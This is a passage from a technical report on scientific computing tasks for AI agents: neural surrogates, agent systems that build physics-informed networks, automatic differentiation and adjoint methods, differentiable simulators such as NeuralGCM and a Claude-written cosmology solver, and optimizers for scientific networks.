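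For seepage through rock, Huang and colleagues found that a surrogate with an error below 1% needed more than 30,000 uses. With 1,000 training simulations, the number rose to about 900,000 on their finest grid. *DGNet* (2026) reports a better result for a model of nerve signals, where a network matched a conventional solver's accuracy in a fraction of the computing time, although that comparison covers only the time to produce an answer.

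The possible speedup is also limited when the surrogate replaces only one step of a larger simulation. If that step takes 20% of the running time, even an instant surrogate can't save more than 20%. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) tested a surrogate against the working solver at equal fidelity, timed the whole simulation and reported a negative result. It also found no published case in which replacing a minor step had measurably sped up a full simulation.

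These results weaken the argument that scientific tasks should be exempt because the science can't be done without training a network. That may be true of a particular task, but someone would have to check it by comparing the network with a good solver at equal accuracy. A task description's claim that machine learning is necessary is poor evidence, because 79% of the favourable papers in this field skipped a fair comparison.

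### What agents do when they build surrogates

Three systems from 2025 show the work in detail. All three use existing language models as agents without training them on the tasks, so they are evidence of which skills the work requires, but not of what an agent would retain after reinforcement learning.

*PINNsAgent* (Wuwu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the narrowest of these systems and mainly chooses settings. Wuwu, Gao and colleagues first ran 3,000 training experiments on equations from PINNacle, a benchmark for physics-informed networks. Given a new equation, the system finds the most similar one in these records and starts from the settings that worked best there. GPT-4 then has five rounds to improve them. It can change the type of network, its width and depth, the optimizer, the size of training steps, and the number of points at which the equation is checked during training.

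PINNsAgent matched or beat both random search and Bayesian search, a standard automatic tuning method, on 12 of 14 equations. For one fluid-flow equation, its error was about 470 times lower than random search's. However, it did worse than the best results published with PINNacle on eight equations, better on four and the same on two.

*Lang-PINN* (He, You and colleagues, 2025) also writes the equation and the code, dividing the work among four agents. One turns a plain-English description into an equation, another picks a type of network to suit it, and a third writes the program in separate modules. The fourth runs the program, reads the error messages and training curves, and sends back the module that seems to be at fault. More than 80% of its programs for one- and two-dimensional problems ran successfully, compared with typically less than 35% for three competing systems.

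He and colleagues report that Lang-PINN's errors are up to three to five orders of magnitude lower than those of other agent systems. The gap is smaller against PINNacle's published results, and Lang-PINN did worse on four equations. Some of the agent baselines also look weak. For a problem about chemical patterns, He and colleagues list PINNsAgent's average error as 337 million, while Wuwu and colleagues had reported 0.0043. The two teams may have run the system differently, but PINNsAgent's own published errors are lower than Lang-PINN's on three of the 14 equations.

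*AgenticSciML* (Jiang and Karniadakis, 2025) gives its agents the most freedom. One agent writes a complete first solution. A proposer and a critic then debate improvements for four rounds, an engineer changes the code, a debugger fixes it, and an analyst studies the training logs and plots. The agents can look up 70 summaries of known techniques. They keep weak solutions as well as strong ones, because a poor attempt sometimes leads to a good one two steps later.

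On six problems, the error of AgenticSciML's best solution was 10.3 to 11,169 times lower than that of the system's own first attempt. The paper's claim of four orders of magnitude comes from the upper figure. The abstract mentions "human-designed baselines", but none of these factors is measured against one. The first attempt came from a single call to a small model, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 Mini, while the final solution was the best of 8 to 20 attempts and had input from stronger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on four of the problems.

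The record factor is for Burgers' equation, a simple model of how steep waves form. The score mostly measured the network's error in satisfying the equation and its boundary conditions, which training also minimised, though a plot does show the result closely matching a conventional solver's. The instructions for this problem forbade numerical methods. Another problem asked for a network that computes integrals and ruled out ordinary numerical integration, which would have taken a few lines of code. These tasks have mathematical goals, but the instructions left the agents no way to reach them without machine learning.

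### Which steps need physics

The trajectories of these systems mix general machine learning with physics and mathematics. The table groups the main steps by the knowledge each requires.

| Step | Example | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing width, depth and step size | PINNsAgent's five rounds of tuning | Any neural network project |
| Finding and fixing faulty code | Lang-PINN rewrites only the module that failed | Any neural network project |
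| Rescuing unstable training | AgenticSciML limits a setting that had made the loss blow up | Any neural network project |
| Choosing the type of network | Lang-PINN considers whether the solution repeats and how irregular the region is | Both |
| Setting and scheduling loss weights | AgenticSciML raises the weight of an equation term from 0 to 0.1 over 50 passes through the data | Both |
| Deciding where to place training points | AgenticSciML puts 30% of them mostly near a difficult corner | Both |
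| Writing down the equation and its boundary conditions | Lang-PINN works from a description in English | Physics |
| Using known properties of the solution | AgenticSciML makes part of a network linear because integration is linear | Mathematics or physics |

One of AgenticSciML's problems shows how closely these steps depend on each other. The agents had to solve ∇²u = 1 on an L-shaped region, where ∇²u is the sum of the second derivatives of u in x and y. Because (x² + y²)/4 already satisfies the equation, they had the network learn only the difference between this formula and the true solution. They also added two terms with trainable coefficients to describe how the solution behaves at the inner corner. The mathematics was good, but the engineer agent made a programming mistake that kept the gradient from reaching the coefficients, so both stayed at zero throughout training and the corner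 terms had no effect.

The solution's error was still 927 times lower than the first attempt's, thanks to the formula, better placement of training points and a longer training schedule. Catching the mistake would have required no knowledge of the equation. A person who trains language models would also look for it by checking which values change during training.

The physics still matters. Jiang and Karniadakis say that the winning solutions to two of the six problems came mainly from mathematical analysis, and that those to three others came from combining and refining published methods. But an agent can't test a mathematical idea about a network without training the network. In five of the six experiments, training took more time than the agents' reasoning and coding combined.

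### From one equation to a genome

Surrogates range from tiny networks to some of the largest models in science. Each training attempt on AgenticSciML's simplest problem, fitting a curve to 200 points, took about four minutes. Zhang and colleagues used up to 420,000 seconds (nearly five days) of computing to run the simulations and train a single network that predicts flow past obstacles.

Zhang and colleagues used scaling laws to decide how to divide such a budget between more simulations and more training. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to small training runs, that predict the best way to use more computing power. Language model developers use them to choose between a bigger model and more text. An agent that applied them to a fluid surrogate would be using one of the central methods of language model research.

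Some surrogates start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data so that others can adapt it. Zhang and colleagues tested two families: Poseidon, which was trained on many kinds of fluid flow, and HalfWalrus, which was trained on a wider range of physical systems. An agent that adapts either one is fine-tuning it, as it would a language model. The foundation models weren't always the better choice. At the largest budget for obstacle flows, a Fourier network trained from scratch was the most cost-effective, even though the comparison excluded the cost of pretraining the foundation models.

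For interatomic potentials, much of the computation goes into generating the data. Open Molecules 2025, a dataset from a project led by Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, contains more than 100 million quantum calculations, which took about six billion processor-hours.

The biggest training runs are in biology. ESM3, a 2024 protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, has 98 billion weights and took about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate of six per weight per letter, roughly 300,000 times as many as two hours of training for the flow network. Neither model imitates a particular simulation, so they are surrogates only in a loose sense.

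Evo 2 and ESM3 are trained much like language models. Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, as a language model learns to predict the next word fragment, while ESM3 learns to fill in hidden parts of a protein's description. To train models this large, engineers have to clean enormous datasets, divide one model among many chips and keep a run going for weeks despite hardware failures. Both models fall outside the object definition because neither is a general-purpose AI system. But an agent that had learned to train Evo 2 would have many of the skills needed to train a large language model.

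## Automatic differentiation and simulators that supply gradients

Scientists sometimes replace a slow simulator with a neural network, but they can also keep the simulator and write it so that it computes derivatives along with its results. One such derivative is how quickly the drag on an obstacle falls as the obstacle gets narrower. With a derivative for every input, they can follow the gradient to improve a design or fit unknown quantities to measurements. Engineers train neural networks in the same way and with the same software, so an agent that writes such a simulator is using a machine learning engineer's tools, though it may not be training anything.

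### How a program can compute its own derivatives

Any numerical program, however long, is a sequence of simple operations such as additions, multiplications and sines. Each of these has a simple derivative, and automatic differentiation combines them using the chain rule. If y depends on v and v depends on x, then

dy/dx = (dy/dv) × (dv/dx)

The software applies this rule to the operations the program carried out, using the numbers from that run. The program can therefore contain loops and branches, and the answer is exact apart from rounding.

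Finite differences are a simpler alternative. The scientist runs the program with input x, runs it again with x + h, and divides the change in the output by h:

df/dx ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h

Finite differences give only an approximate gradient, and the step size h is hard to choose. If h is too large, the estimate is inaccurate where the function curves, and if it is too small, rounding errors overwhelm the difference. A gradient for a million inputs also takes a million extra runs.

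Symbolic differentiation turns a formula into a formula for its derivative, as students do by hand. It is exact, but it needs a formula as input, and the result can become very long. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) shows this by repeatedly feeding the short formula 4x(1 − x) into itself. By the fourth round, the unsimplified derivative has four terms, each a product of several brackets. Automatic differentiation avoids this growth because it works with numbers throughout.

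Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients for neural networks, is a special case of automatic differentiation. It treats the network's weights as the inputs and the loss as the output, and works backwards from the loss.

Working backwards is called reverse mode. The software first runs the program and records the intermediate values, then traces the influence of every input on one output. Forward mode instead starts from one input and carries its derivative along as the program runs. If a program has n inputs and m outputs and takes time C to run, all its derivatives take roughly

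n × c × C in forward mode, or m × c × C in reverse mode,

where c is typically 2 or 3. A loss is a single output, so reverse mode gives the whole gradient for a few times the cost of one run, whether there are ten inputs or ten billion. Baydin and colleagues timed a formula for the energy of a mixed fluid with 50 inputs. Reverse mode took about twice as long as the formula itself, forward mode about eight times and finite differences about 29 times. The drawback of reverse mode is memory, because the record of intermediate values gets longer with every operation.

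### Two steps of decay

Suppose a substance decays at a rate proportional to the amount x that is left:

dx/dt = −kx

The simplest way to simulate this is Euler's method, which treats the rate as constant over a short time step. With a step of 0.1, each new amount is (1 − 0.1k) times the old one. If k = 2 and the starting amount x₀ is 1, two steps give

x₁ = (1 − 0.1k) x₀ = 0.8
x₂ = (1 − 0.1k) x₁ = 0.64

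To find out how x₂ depends on k, reverse mode starts from the last step. There, k affects x₂ directly, at a rate of −0.1x₁ = −0.08. But k also affected x₁ in the first step, at a rate of −0.1x₀ = −0.1, and every change in x₁ changes x₂ by 0.8 times as much. Adding the two effects gives

dx₂/dk = −0.08 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.16

A finite difference confirms this. Raising k to 2.01 lowers x₂ to 0.638401, a change of −0.1599 per unit of k.

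This calculation involves no learning, since it uses no data or loss function and leaves k at 2. A chemist who had measured 0.7 could use the derivative to lower k until the simulation matched, at about 1.63. She would then be fitting a single number with a physical meaning, which is closer to fitting a straight line to measurements than to training a network.

The answer is also the exact derivative of the two-step program, not of real decay. The true solution is e^(−kt), whose derivative with respect to k after 0.2 units of time is −0.134. Smaller steps would bring the two derivatives closer together.

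### The adjoint equation

Simulators of weather or fluids do the same backward bookkeeping with millions of values at once. Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a survey of differentiable simulators, write one time step as

s_{t+1} = Φ(s_t, θ)

where s_t is the full state at step t and θ holds whatever the scientist wants to adjust. Let λ_t be the derivative of the loss L with respect to the state at step t, counting all its later consequences. Starting from the final state, the computer works backwards with the adjoint equation:

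λ_t = A_tᵀ λ_{t+1} + ∂L/∂s_t

A_t is a matrix that describes how each value in the new state depends on each value in the old one, and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. The last term is the direct effect of that state on the loss, which matters if there was a measurement at that moment. The gradient then adds up the effect of θ in every step:

dL/dθ = Σ B_tᵀ λ_{t+1}

where B_t describes how the new state depends on θ. In the decay example, L is simply x₂, so λ₂ = 1 and λ₁ = 0.8, and the sum is the −0.16 already found.

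A scientist can derive these equations on paper and program them by hand, or let the software do it. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent if both start from the simulator's discrete steps. Starting from the original differential equation instead gives a slightly different answer, −0.134 in the decay example.

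### Older than deep learning

These methods originated outside machine learning. Robert Wengert published forward mode as a general technique in 1964, and people often credit Seppo Linnainmaa with the first published description of reverse mode, in 1970. Backpropagation became famous only in 1986. *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Baydin and Pearlmutter, 2014) says that reverse mode came before backpropagation and generalizes it.

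Weather forecasters took up adjoint models in the 1980s. A forecast has to start from the current state of the whole atmosphere, but instruments measure only parts of it. Forecasters therefore look for the starting state u₀ that best reproduces recent observations yᵢ when they run the simulator from it:

L(u₀) = ½ Σ wᵢ ‖H(u(tᵢ)) − yᵢ‖²

Here u(tᵢ) is the simulated atmosphere at the time of observation i, H calculates what the instrument would have measured, and wᵢ is the weight given to that observation. An adjoint model computes the gradient, and the forecasters use it to adjust u₀ and reduce L. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts developed this into a method called 4D-Var, which Sapienza and colleagues describe as one of the most advanced ways to combine a model with observations. The procedure resembles training a network, with a loss, a gradient and repeated small corrections,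 but it produces an estimate of the weather at one moment, and the next forecast needs a new estimate.

Engineers have used adjoints for decades to shape wings, and glaciologists use them to infer the friction beneath ice sheets. Most weather centres wrote their adjoint code by hand, but oceanographers in the ECCO consortium, which estimates the state of the world's oceans, began generating theirs with automatic differentiation software around 1999. An exclusion rule triggered by the use of such software would cover the ocean model but not a weather centre's hand-written code, although the two serve much the same purpose.

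### A cosmology solver written by Claude

A recent project shows how much machine learning engineering an agent practises when it builds a differentiable simulator. The cosmic microwave background is the faint afterglow of the Big Bang, and its pattern across the sky depends on quantities such as the amount of dark matter. A Boltzmann solver predicts that pattern by following light, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter through the early universe. Cosmologists run the solver repeatedly with different values for these quantities to find those that fit the telescope data. With gradients, they can tell which way to change the values, so the search needs far fewer runs.

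*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, to write such a solver in JAX. JAX is a Python library from Google that provides automatic differentiation and runs on accelerators, chips specialised for heavy computation. Engineers also use it to train large language models. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, knew the science in outline but couldn't have written the solver in a reasonable time.

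Claude had a plan, a file for recording progress and failed attempts, and the source code of CLASS, one of the two standard Boltzmann solvers. Its instructions were to keep testing its code against CLASS. The target was agreement to within 0.1%, which is about how closely CLASS matches the other standard solver, CAMB. After a few days, with several restarts, Claude's solver agreed with CLASS to within 1% across its various outputs. In some regimes, the agreement was not good enough for real research.

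Some of the mistakes were elementary. For a while, Claude tested the code at only one set of cosmological values, so it missed bugs that appeared at others. It also made mistakes with gauge conventions, which are different choices of coordinates for describing the same ripples in the early universe. It spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted immediately. Still, Mishra-Sharma estimates that comparable human projects take months to years.

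Cosmologists write such solvers themselves for the same scientific reasons. *ABCMB* (Zhou, Giovanetti and Liu, 2026) is written in JAX and also agrees with CLASS to within 1%, and *SymBoltz.jl* (Sletmoen, 2025) is written in the programming language Julia. None of these projects needs a neural network.

The table lists the main skills that Claude's project called for.

| Skill | Why the solver needs it | Does a machine learning engineer need it? |
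|---|---|---|
| Solving stiff equations | Some quantities change far faster than others | Rarely |
| Cosmology and its conventions | The equations and their coordinates have to be right | No |
| Tracing errors through coupled modules | A small error in how the first atoms formed shifts every later result | Yes |
| Testing against a reference | CLASS shows whether each change helped | Yes |
| Writing JAX code | The software has to differentiate the whole program | Yes, in JAX or a similar library |
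| Running long jobs on accelerators | The solver has to run fast enough for repeated use | Yes |

The decay example can show stiffness. If k is 30 and the step is still 0.1, each Euler step multiplies x by 1 − 3 = −2, so the simulated amount goes from 1 to −2, 4 and −8 instead of shrinking towards zero. An implicit method avoids this by using the rate at the end of the step, which gives x/(1 + 0.1k), or 0.25 after one step. Mishra-Sharma's sample entry for the progress file records this kind of switch from an explicit method to an implicit one.

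Machine learning engineers encounter the same arithmetic in training. Gradient descent on the loss ½kx² changes x to (1 − ηk)x, which is the Euler update with the learning rate η in place of the time step. A learning rate that is too large makes training blow up for the same reason. Engineers usually fix this by lowering η and seldom need an implicit solver.

The overlap in JAX is more direct. *HIcosmo* (2026), which describes another differentiable cosmology program, explains that mature codes use adaptive step sizes, data-dependent branches, and calls to compiled libraries, none of which JAX can trace. Making the whole calculation differentiable therefore meant systematically rewriting the numerical routines. Moving a language model's training code to JAX involves working around many of the same restrictions.

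The Boltzmann solver is not machine learning engineering under the activity definition, because Claude didn't train a model. It isn't under the object definition either. The answer is less clear under the effect definition, because four of the six skills in the table are useful for AI research. But three of those four are general programming skills that an agent could also practise on a web server, and only JAX is specific to this kind of work.

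A developer could easily turn the project into a training environment, with the comparison against CLASS as the verifier. The mistakes Mishra-Sharma reports were in testing and cosmology. Attempts would probably differ most in those areas, so an agent like Opus 4.6 would have learned more about them than about JAX. But this is one person's account of one project, and newer agents may fail for other reasons.

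### Training a network inside a simulator

Some differentiable simulators do contain a neural network. The cells of a global weather model are often too large to represent individual clouds, so traditional models estimate the effects of clouds with hand-tuned formulas. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, replaced these formulas with a network in a model called NeuralGCM. In simplified form, each time step of length h is

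s_{t+1} = s_t + h [F(s_t) + N_θ(s_t)]

where F is a conventional solver for large-scale air movement, written in JAX, and N_θ is the network. The network examines one column of air at a time and predicts how clouds, radiation, rain and other small-scale processes will change it.

Researchers had usually trained such networks separately and then inserted them into a finished simulator, and the combination often became unstable. *Diff-NekRS* (2026), which describes a fluid solver with a network inside it, explains that the network receives states from recorded data during one-step training, but in use it receives states that its own earlier corrections have altered.

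Kochkov and colleagues instead trained the network inside the solver. They ran the whole model to make a forecast, compared it with records of past weather, and sent the gradient back through hundreds of time steps to the network's weights. This works only if F is differentiable, because the gradient has to pass through F to reach each earlier step. Training began with 6-hour forecasts and gradually extended them to 5 days. Kochkov and colleagues found this schedule critical because the model was at first too inaccurate for longer forecasts to be useful.

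Much of the remaining work was ordinary network training. The team used the popular optimizer Adam, raised the learning rate over the first 2,000 training steps, and began lowering it after step 15,000. For the versions that make a single forecast, they balanced five loss terms with weights from 0.1 to 20. NeuralGCM was competitive with the best machine learning models for forecasts of 1 to 10 days and with the European centre's ensemble forecasts for 1 to 15 days. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) examines a newer version that was also trained on satellite measurements of rain and snow. That version still holds the global average surface pressure fixed to keep the model stable.

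*New Wine in an Old Bottle* (2026) extends the approach to the oceans with NeuralPOM, which adds a neural network to the long-established Princeton Ocean Model. The network first learns single corrections from stored forecasts, then trains through several steps of the differentiable ocean model, and finally trains on full 10-day runs. In tests that left out parts of this procedure, training through the physics kept temperature, salinity and currents stable when the network made hourly corrections, while the 10-day runs reduced gradual drift. The first two stages are called "pretrain" and "midtrain", which are also standard terms in language model development.

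Building NeuralGCM or NeuralPOM is machine learning engineering under the activity definition, and an agent that built either one would practise both numerical physics and network training. If the agent is given a working solver and only has to train the network, most of the job is machine learning.

The same model can also support a task that involves no training. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) uses an already trained NeuralGCM to search for starting conditions that lead to extreme heatwaves. The gradient passes through the same solver and network, but the search changes only the starting conditions and leaves the weights fixed. *NeuralOGCM* (2025) describes an intermediate case, an ocean model in which one training run adjusts both a network's weights and some physical parameters of the solver.

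*Sounding the Black Box* (2026) presents a way to train a network inside a simulator that supplies no gradients, so the simulator doesn't strictly need to be differentiable.

### Where the gradients fail

A mathematically correct gradient can still be useless, because the adjoint equation multiplies by A_t at every step, so effects can shrink or grow exponentially. In the decay example, each step multiplies by 0.8, and after 100 steps the starting amount has almost no influence on the result. If each step multiplied by 1.1 instead, the influence would grow about 14,000-fold over 100 steps and about 5 × 10²⁰-fold over 500.

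Chaotic systems such as the weather behave like the second case. Tiny changes at the start lead to very different outcomes, so the loss rises and falls too sharply for its slope at one point to be much help in choosing the next step. Metz, Freeman and Schoenholz (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, found the same failure in physics simulators, recurrent neural networks (which process a sequence step by step) and the training of learned optimizers. An agent that works out why the gradients in a fluid simulator have exploded is therefore practising a diagnosis that also applies to neural networks, even if its own task doesn't involve one.

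Kochkov and colleagues dealt with chaos partly by changing the loss. For longer forecasts, they removed more of the fine detail that nobody could predict that far ahead, so the model wasn't penalised for putting a small storm in slightly the wrong place. Another option is to stop the gradient from passing between time steps. According to *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024), this prevents exploding gradients, but the gradient's error grows with the square of the number of steps.

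Long runs can also exhaust the computer's memory, because reverse mode needs the intermediate states in reverse order. If each state takes 100 megabytes, a run of 10,000 steps needs a terabyte. Checkpointing reduces memory use by storing only some states and recomputing the others when needed. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the computer holds 100 checkpoints plus the 100 states of the segment it is working on, or about 20 gigabytes, but the recomputation adds roughly one extra run of the simulation. Better schedules exist, but *Optimal Checkpointing for Adjoint Multistage Time-Stepping Schemes* (2021) reports that they are hard to implement, and many adjoint models use poor ones or none. Engineers also use checkpointing to train large language models, where the stored values come from a network's layers instead of time steps.

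Other failures require knowledge of numerical methods. Sapienza and colleagues give an example with two equations whose solution is constant. A solver that adjusts its step size measures no error in a constant solution, so it takes larger and larger steps. Those steps are far too large for the derivative, which isn't constant. The program returned a derivative of about 6,278 when the right answer was about 213. The fix was to have the solver check the error in the derivative as well.

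Stopping a solver early can also make the gradient inaccurate. Many simulators compute each time step by repeatedly refining a guess, and programmers often save effort by using a gradient formula that assumes the refinement has finished. Shu and colleagues tested such a formula on a simulated chain of weights joined by springs. When the springs were very stiff and the solver stopped after a few rounds, the formula gave a gradient almost at right angles to the true one.

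The damage depended on the problem. In a separate test with softer springs, Shu and colleagues tried to recover the stiffness of each spring in 40 chains. When the target data came from the same unfinished solver, the flawed gradient did about as well as the exact one with two or more rounds, but when the data came from a fully converged solver, the exact gradient did better in all 40 cases with up to four rounds. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) adds that a coarse solver doesn't need to converge fully when a network is training through it, which can save a lot of computation.

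Rounding can matter more than a machine learning engineer would expect, because neural networks usually tolerate low-precision arithmetic, which is faster. In the spring chain, switching from double to single precision changed the loss by at most about 0.02%, but after 160 steps the gradient pointed about 50 degrees away from the correct direction. An engineer could not have detected this error from the size of the gradient.

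Some problems are best solved without the simulator's gradients. Shu and colleagues review evidence that methods which only run the simulator and compare results can do better when objects collide or runs are long. For instance, if a robot hand never touches an object, the gradient may be exactly zero and so give no information about which way to move. An agent that recognises this might drop the differentiable simulator and solve the task by trial and error, even if the task calls for gradients.

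## Optimizers: used, tuned and learned

An optimizer is a rule for turning gradients, or other feedback, into changes that lower a loss, and gradient descent is the simplest one. Scientists and machine learning engineers both talk about optimizers, but they may mean any of three activities:

- Running an optimizer on a scientific problem, for example to find the shape in which a molecule has the least energy.
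- Tuning or designing an optimizer so that it trains a scientific neural network well.
- Training an optimizer, whose update rule then has adjustable values of its own that the agent sets by trying the rule on many example problems.

### Relaxing a molecule

To relax a molecule's geometry, a chemist guesses where the atoms are and then moves them along the forces on them until the forces vanish. In the Lennard-Jones model, a standard simplification, two atoms at a distance d have the energy

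E(d) = ε[(d₀/d)¹² − 2(d₀/d)⁶]

where d₀ is the distance with the lowest energy and ε sets the strength of the attraction. Let both equal 1, and start with the atoms 1.1 apart. The energy is −0.81 and its gradient about 2.68. A step size of 0.01 brings the atoms to 1.073 apart and lowers the energy to −0.88, on the way to the minimum of −1. A step size of 0.1 brings them to 0.83 apart, which is so close that the energy jumps to about +3.1.

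The arithmetic is the same as in network training, but here the optimizer changes atomic positions, and the result is a structure rather than a model. Chemists rarely write the optimizer themselves. Standard software offers BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the energy from successive gradients, and FIRE, which moves the atoms toward lower energy and adjusts their speed. An agent that calls either one learns little about machine learning, just as it would from running AlphaFold.

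The harder problem is that a cluster of atoms can settle into many different structures. *Learn2Hop* (Merchant, Metz and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a cluster of 147 atoms could have 10⁶⁰ structures. Chemists therefore use methods such as basin hopping, which repeatedly shakes the atoms, relaxes them and either keeps or rejects the new structure.

### Tuning a solver under a budget

Some scientific tasks ask the agent to tune the numerical method itself. *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models do this. In each task, the model chooses one setting of a physics solver, such as the number of cells, the length of the time step or when an iterative calculation stops, while the other settings stay fixed at reasonable values. The result must match a reference solution to one of three levels of accuracy, using as little computation as possible.

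The budget matters because the computation grows quickly as the grid gets finer. In the benchmark's simplest heat solver, the amount of computation is the number of cells times the number of time steps, and the time step has to shrink with the square of the cell size. Doubling the number of cells therefore quadruples the number of steps and multiplies the computation by eight.

Eleven solvers cover heat, fluids, solids and plasmas. Cao and colleagues count the arithmetic operations each one uses, so the results don't depend on the computer. For a twelfth solver, the plasma code EPOCH, they measure running time instead and report the results separately. The main benchmark has 2,643 tasks that allow a single guess and 2,304 that allow up to ten trials, with feedback on the error and the amount of computation after each trial.

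Five models succeeded on 45–62% of the single guesses, and on only 34–50% when the task demanded high accuracy. With repeated trials they reached 66–81%, but they used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as a plain scan. Such a scan starts with a coarse setting and refines it by a fixed ratio until the result stops changing. Some attempts skipped the intermediate settings and ended on a solution that hadn't converged. Others began with a needlessly fine grid and then made tiny adjustments. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better. An agent with access to a programming language could also write the scan in a few lines, as Cao and colleagues recommend.

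This looks a lot like hyperparameter search, in which an engineer chooses the settings that training doesn't learn, such as a network's width or the learning rate. Both involve choosing a setting, spending computation on a run, and using the result to choose again. Cao and colleagues also compared the models with Bayesian search, which succeeded about as often but used more computation.

The solver tasks are simpler than tuning a learning rate in one important way. For 13 of the 15 settings in the ten-trial tasks, a finer value is more accurate but takes more compute, so the agent only has to find the coarsest value that is accurate enough. A learning rate works best at an intermediate value, which shifts when the engineer changes the network or the data. Training results also vary with the random starting weights, and an engineer has to check that the network hasn't memorised its training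 examples. The closest match to a learning rate in SimulCost is the relaxation factor, which controls how far an iterative solver moves in each round and also works best at an intermediate value.

Success on one solver setting predicted success on settings of the same type no better than on settings of a different type. Cao and colleagues conclude that training on simulators that need little compute is unlikely to help with those that need a lot. They didn't test this by training a model, so the evidence is indirect. But if skill at choosing a grid hardly carries over to other solver settings, it probably doesn't carry over well to choosing learning rates either. SimulCost isn't machine learning engineering under the activity definition, because none of its tasks involves training a model.

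### Why scientific networks are hard to train

The loss of a physics-informed network contains derivatives of the network's output, which magnify fine detail. Suppose a solution is a sum of waves and training adjusts the height c of each wave c·sin(kx). The second derivative is −k²c·sin(kx), so the squared error in the equation grows with k⁴, and the loss has 10,000 times as much curvature for a wave ten times shorter than another. Gradient descent becomes unstable once the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. Even at that limit, the error in the longer wave shrinks by only 0.02% a step and takes about 3,500 steps to halve.

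Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned. Real training adjusts a network's weights rather than the heights of waves, but *Dynamical Measure Transport and Neural PDE Solvers for Sampling* (2024) states that the same difficulty is well documented for physics-informed networks.

Second-order methods correct for curvature. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives:

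δ = −H⁻¹∇L

Here δ is the change in the weights. In the wave example, Newton's method divides each wave's gradient by its own curvature, so every wave reaches the right height in one step. But H has an entry for every pair of weights, which means 100 million entries for a network with 10,000 weights and 10¹⁸ for one with a billion. The method can also move towards a maximum where the loss curves downwards.

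The Gauss–Newton method avoids the second problem when the loss is a sum of squared errors:

δ = −(JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀr

The list r holds the errors, J describes how each error depends on each weight, I is the identity matrix, and the small number λ keeps the step from getting too large. *Error whitening* (2026) compares the two methods on the Allen–Cahn equation, a common test for physics-informed networks. Newton's method failed to train the network even with twice as many iterations. Gauss–Newton, combined with a method for choosing the points where the equation is checked, gave an error about 100 times smaller than the published result for the point-choosing method alone.

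Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, used Gauss–Newton to look for solutions of fluid equations in which some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. Mathematicians need an extremely accurate approximation of such a solution before they can use it in a proof. For one simplified fluid model, the method reduced the largest equation residual to about 10⁻⁸ in roughly three hours on one graphics chip, while the standard optimizers Adam and L-BFGS left much larger residuals. A second network, trained to correct the first, reduced the residual to about 10⁻¹³, close to the limit set by rounding. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) reports similar precision for harder solutions after rescaling the gradients.

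The method was computationally feasible because these networks had at most tens of thousands of weights. Wang and colleagues also built known symmetries and the solution's behaviour at infinity into the networks, so the results were not due to the optimizer alone. *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning* (2026) likewise argues that methods that account for curvature are not enough by themselves, even with high-precision arithmetic.

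### Training a wavefunction

Neural wavefunctions are difficult for other reasons. In quantum mechanics, a wavefunction Ψ determines how likely the electrons are to be in any given arrangement. A neural wavefunction is a network that takes the electrons' positions and returns Ψ, and training looks for the weights with the lowest energy:

E(θ) = average of E_local(r) over arrangements r drawn from |Ψ_θ(r)|²

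E_local is the energy calculated at one arrangement. Each update changes the network and therefore the arrangements to average over, so there is no fixed dataset. The averages are noisy, and chemists care about energy differences that are a tiny fraction of the total energy.

The most popular method by far, according to *Functional Neural Wavefunction Optimization* (2025), is stochastic reconfiguration. It finds the change in the weights by solving

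(S + λI)δ = −τ∇E

where τ sets the step size and S measures how changes in the weights alter the wavefunction. Two weights may have nearly the same effect on Ψ, and S takes this overlap into account. *Neural Wavefunctions in Quantum Field Theory I* (2026) explains that this is a form of natural gradient descent, a method also known in general machine learning, which measures a step by how much it changes the wavefunction instead of the raw weights.

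S is noisy, hard to invert and computationally demanding. For a network with a million weights, it would have 10¹² entries. MinSR, a newer version of stochastic reconfiguration, gets the same kind of update from a matrix that compares samples, which has only 16 million entries for 4,000 samples. *Stochastic Reconfiguration with Warm-Started SVD* (2025) describes how SPRING adds a form of momentum by reusing the previous update. *Accurate Ab-initio Neural-network Solutions to Large-Scale Electronic Structure Problems* (2025) and *NucleoNet* (2026) both use SPRING.

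### Which way optimizers travel

Recent optimizers have mostly moved from general machine learning into science. K-FAC, developed in 2015 for ordinary neural networks, approximates the curvature one layer at a time. *Topological Order in Neural Wavefunctions* (2025) uses it to train a wavefunction, and Wang and colleagues built their Gauss–Newton method on a K-FAC software library. James Martens, one of K-FAC's inventors, co-wrote their paper.

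SOAP, from 2024, has been adopted more widely. Adam adjusts each weight's step separately, according to the recent size of that weight's gradient. SOAP first rotates the gradient of each weight matrix into a basis where its components are less correlated, then applies Adam there and rotates the result back. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, it tracks two million correlations, whereas a full curvature matrix would have 10¹² entries.

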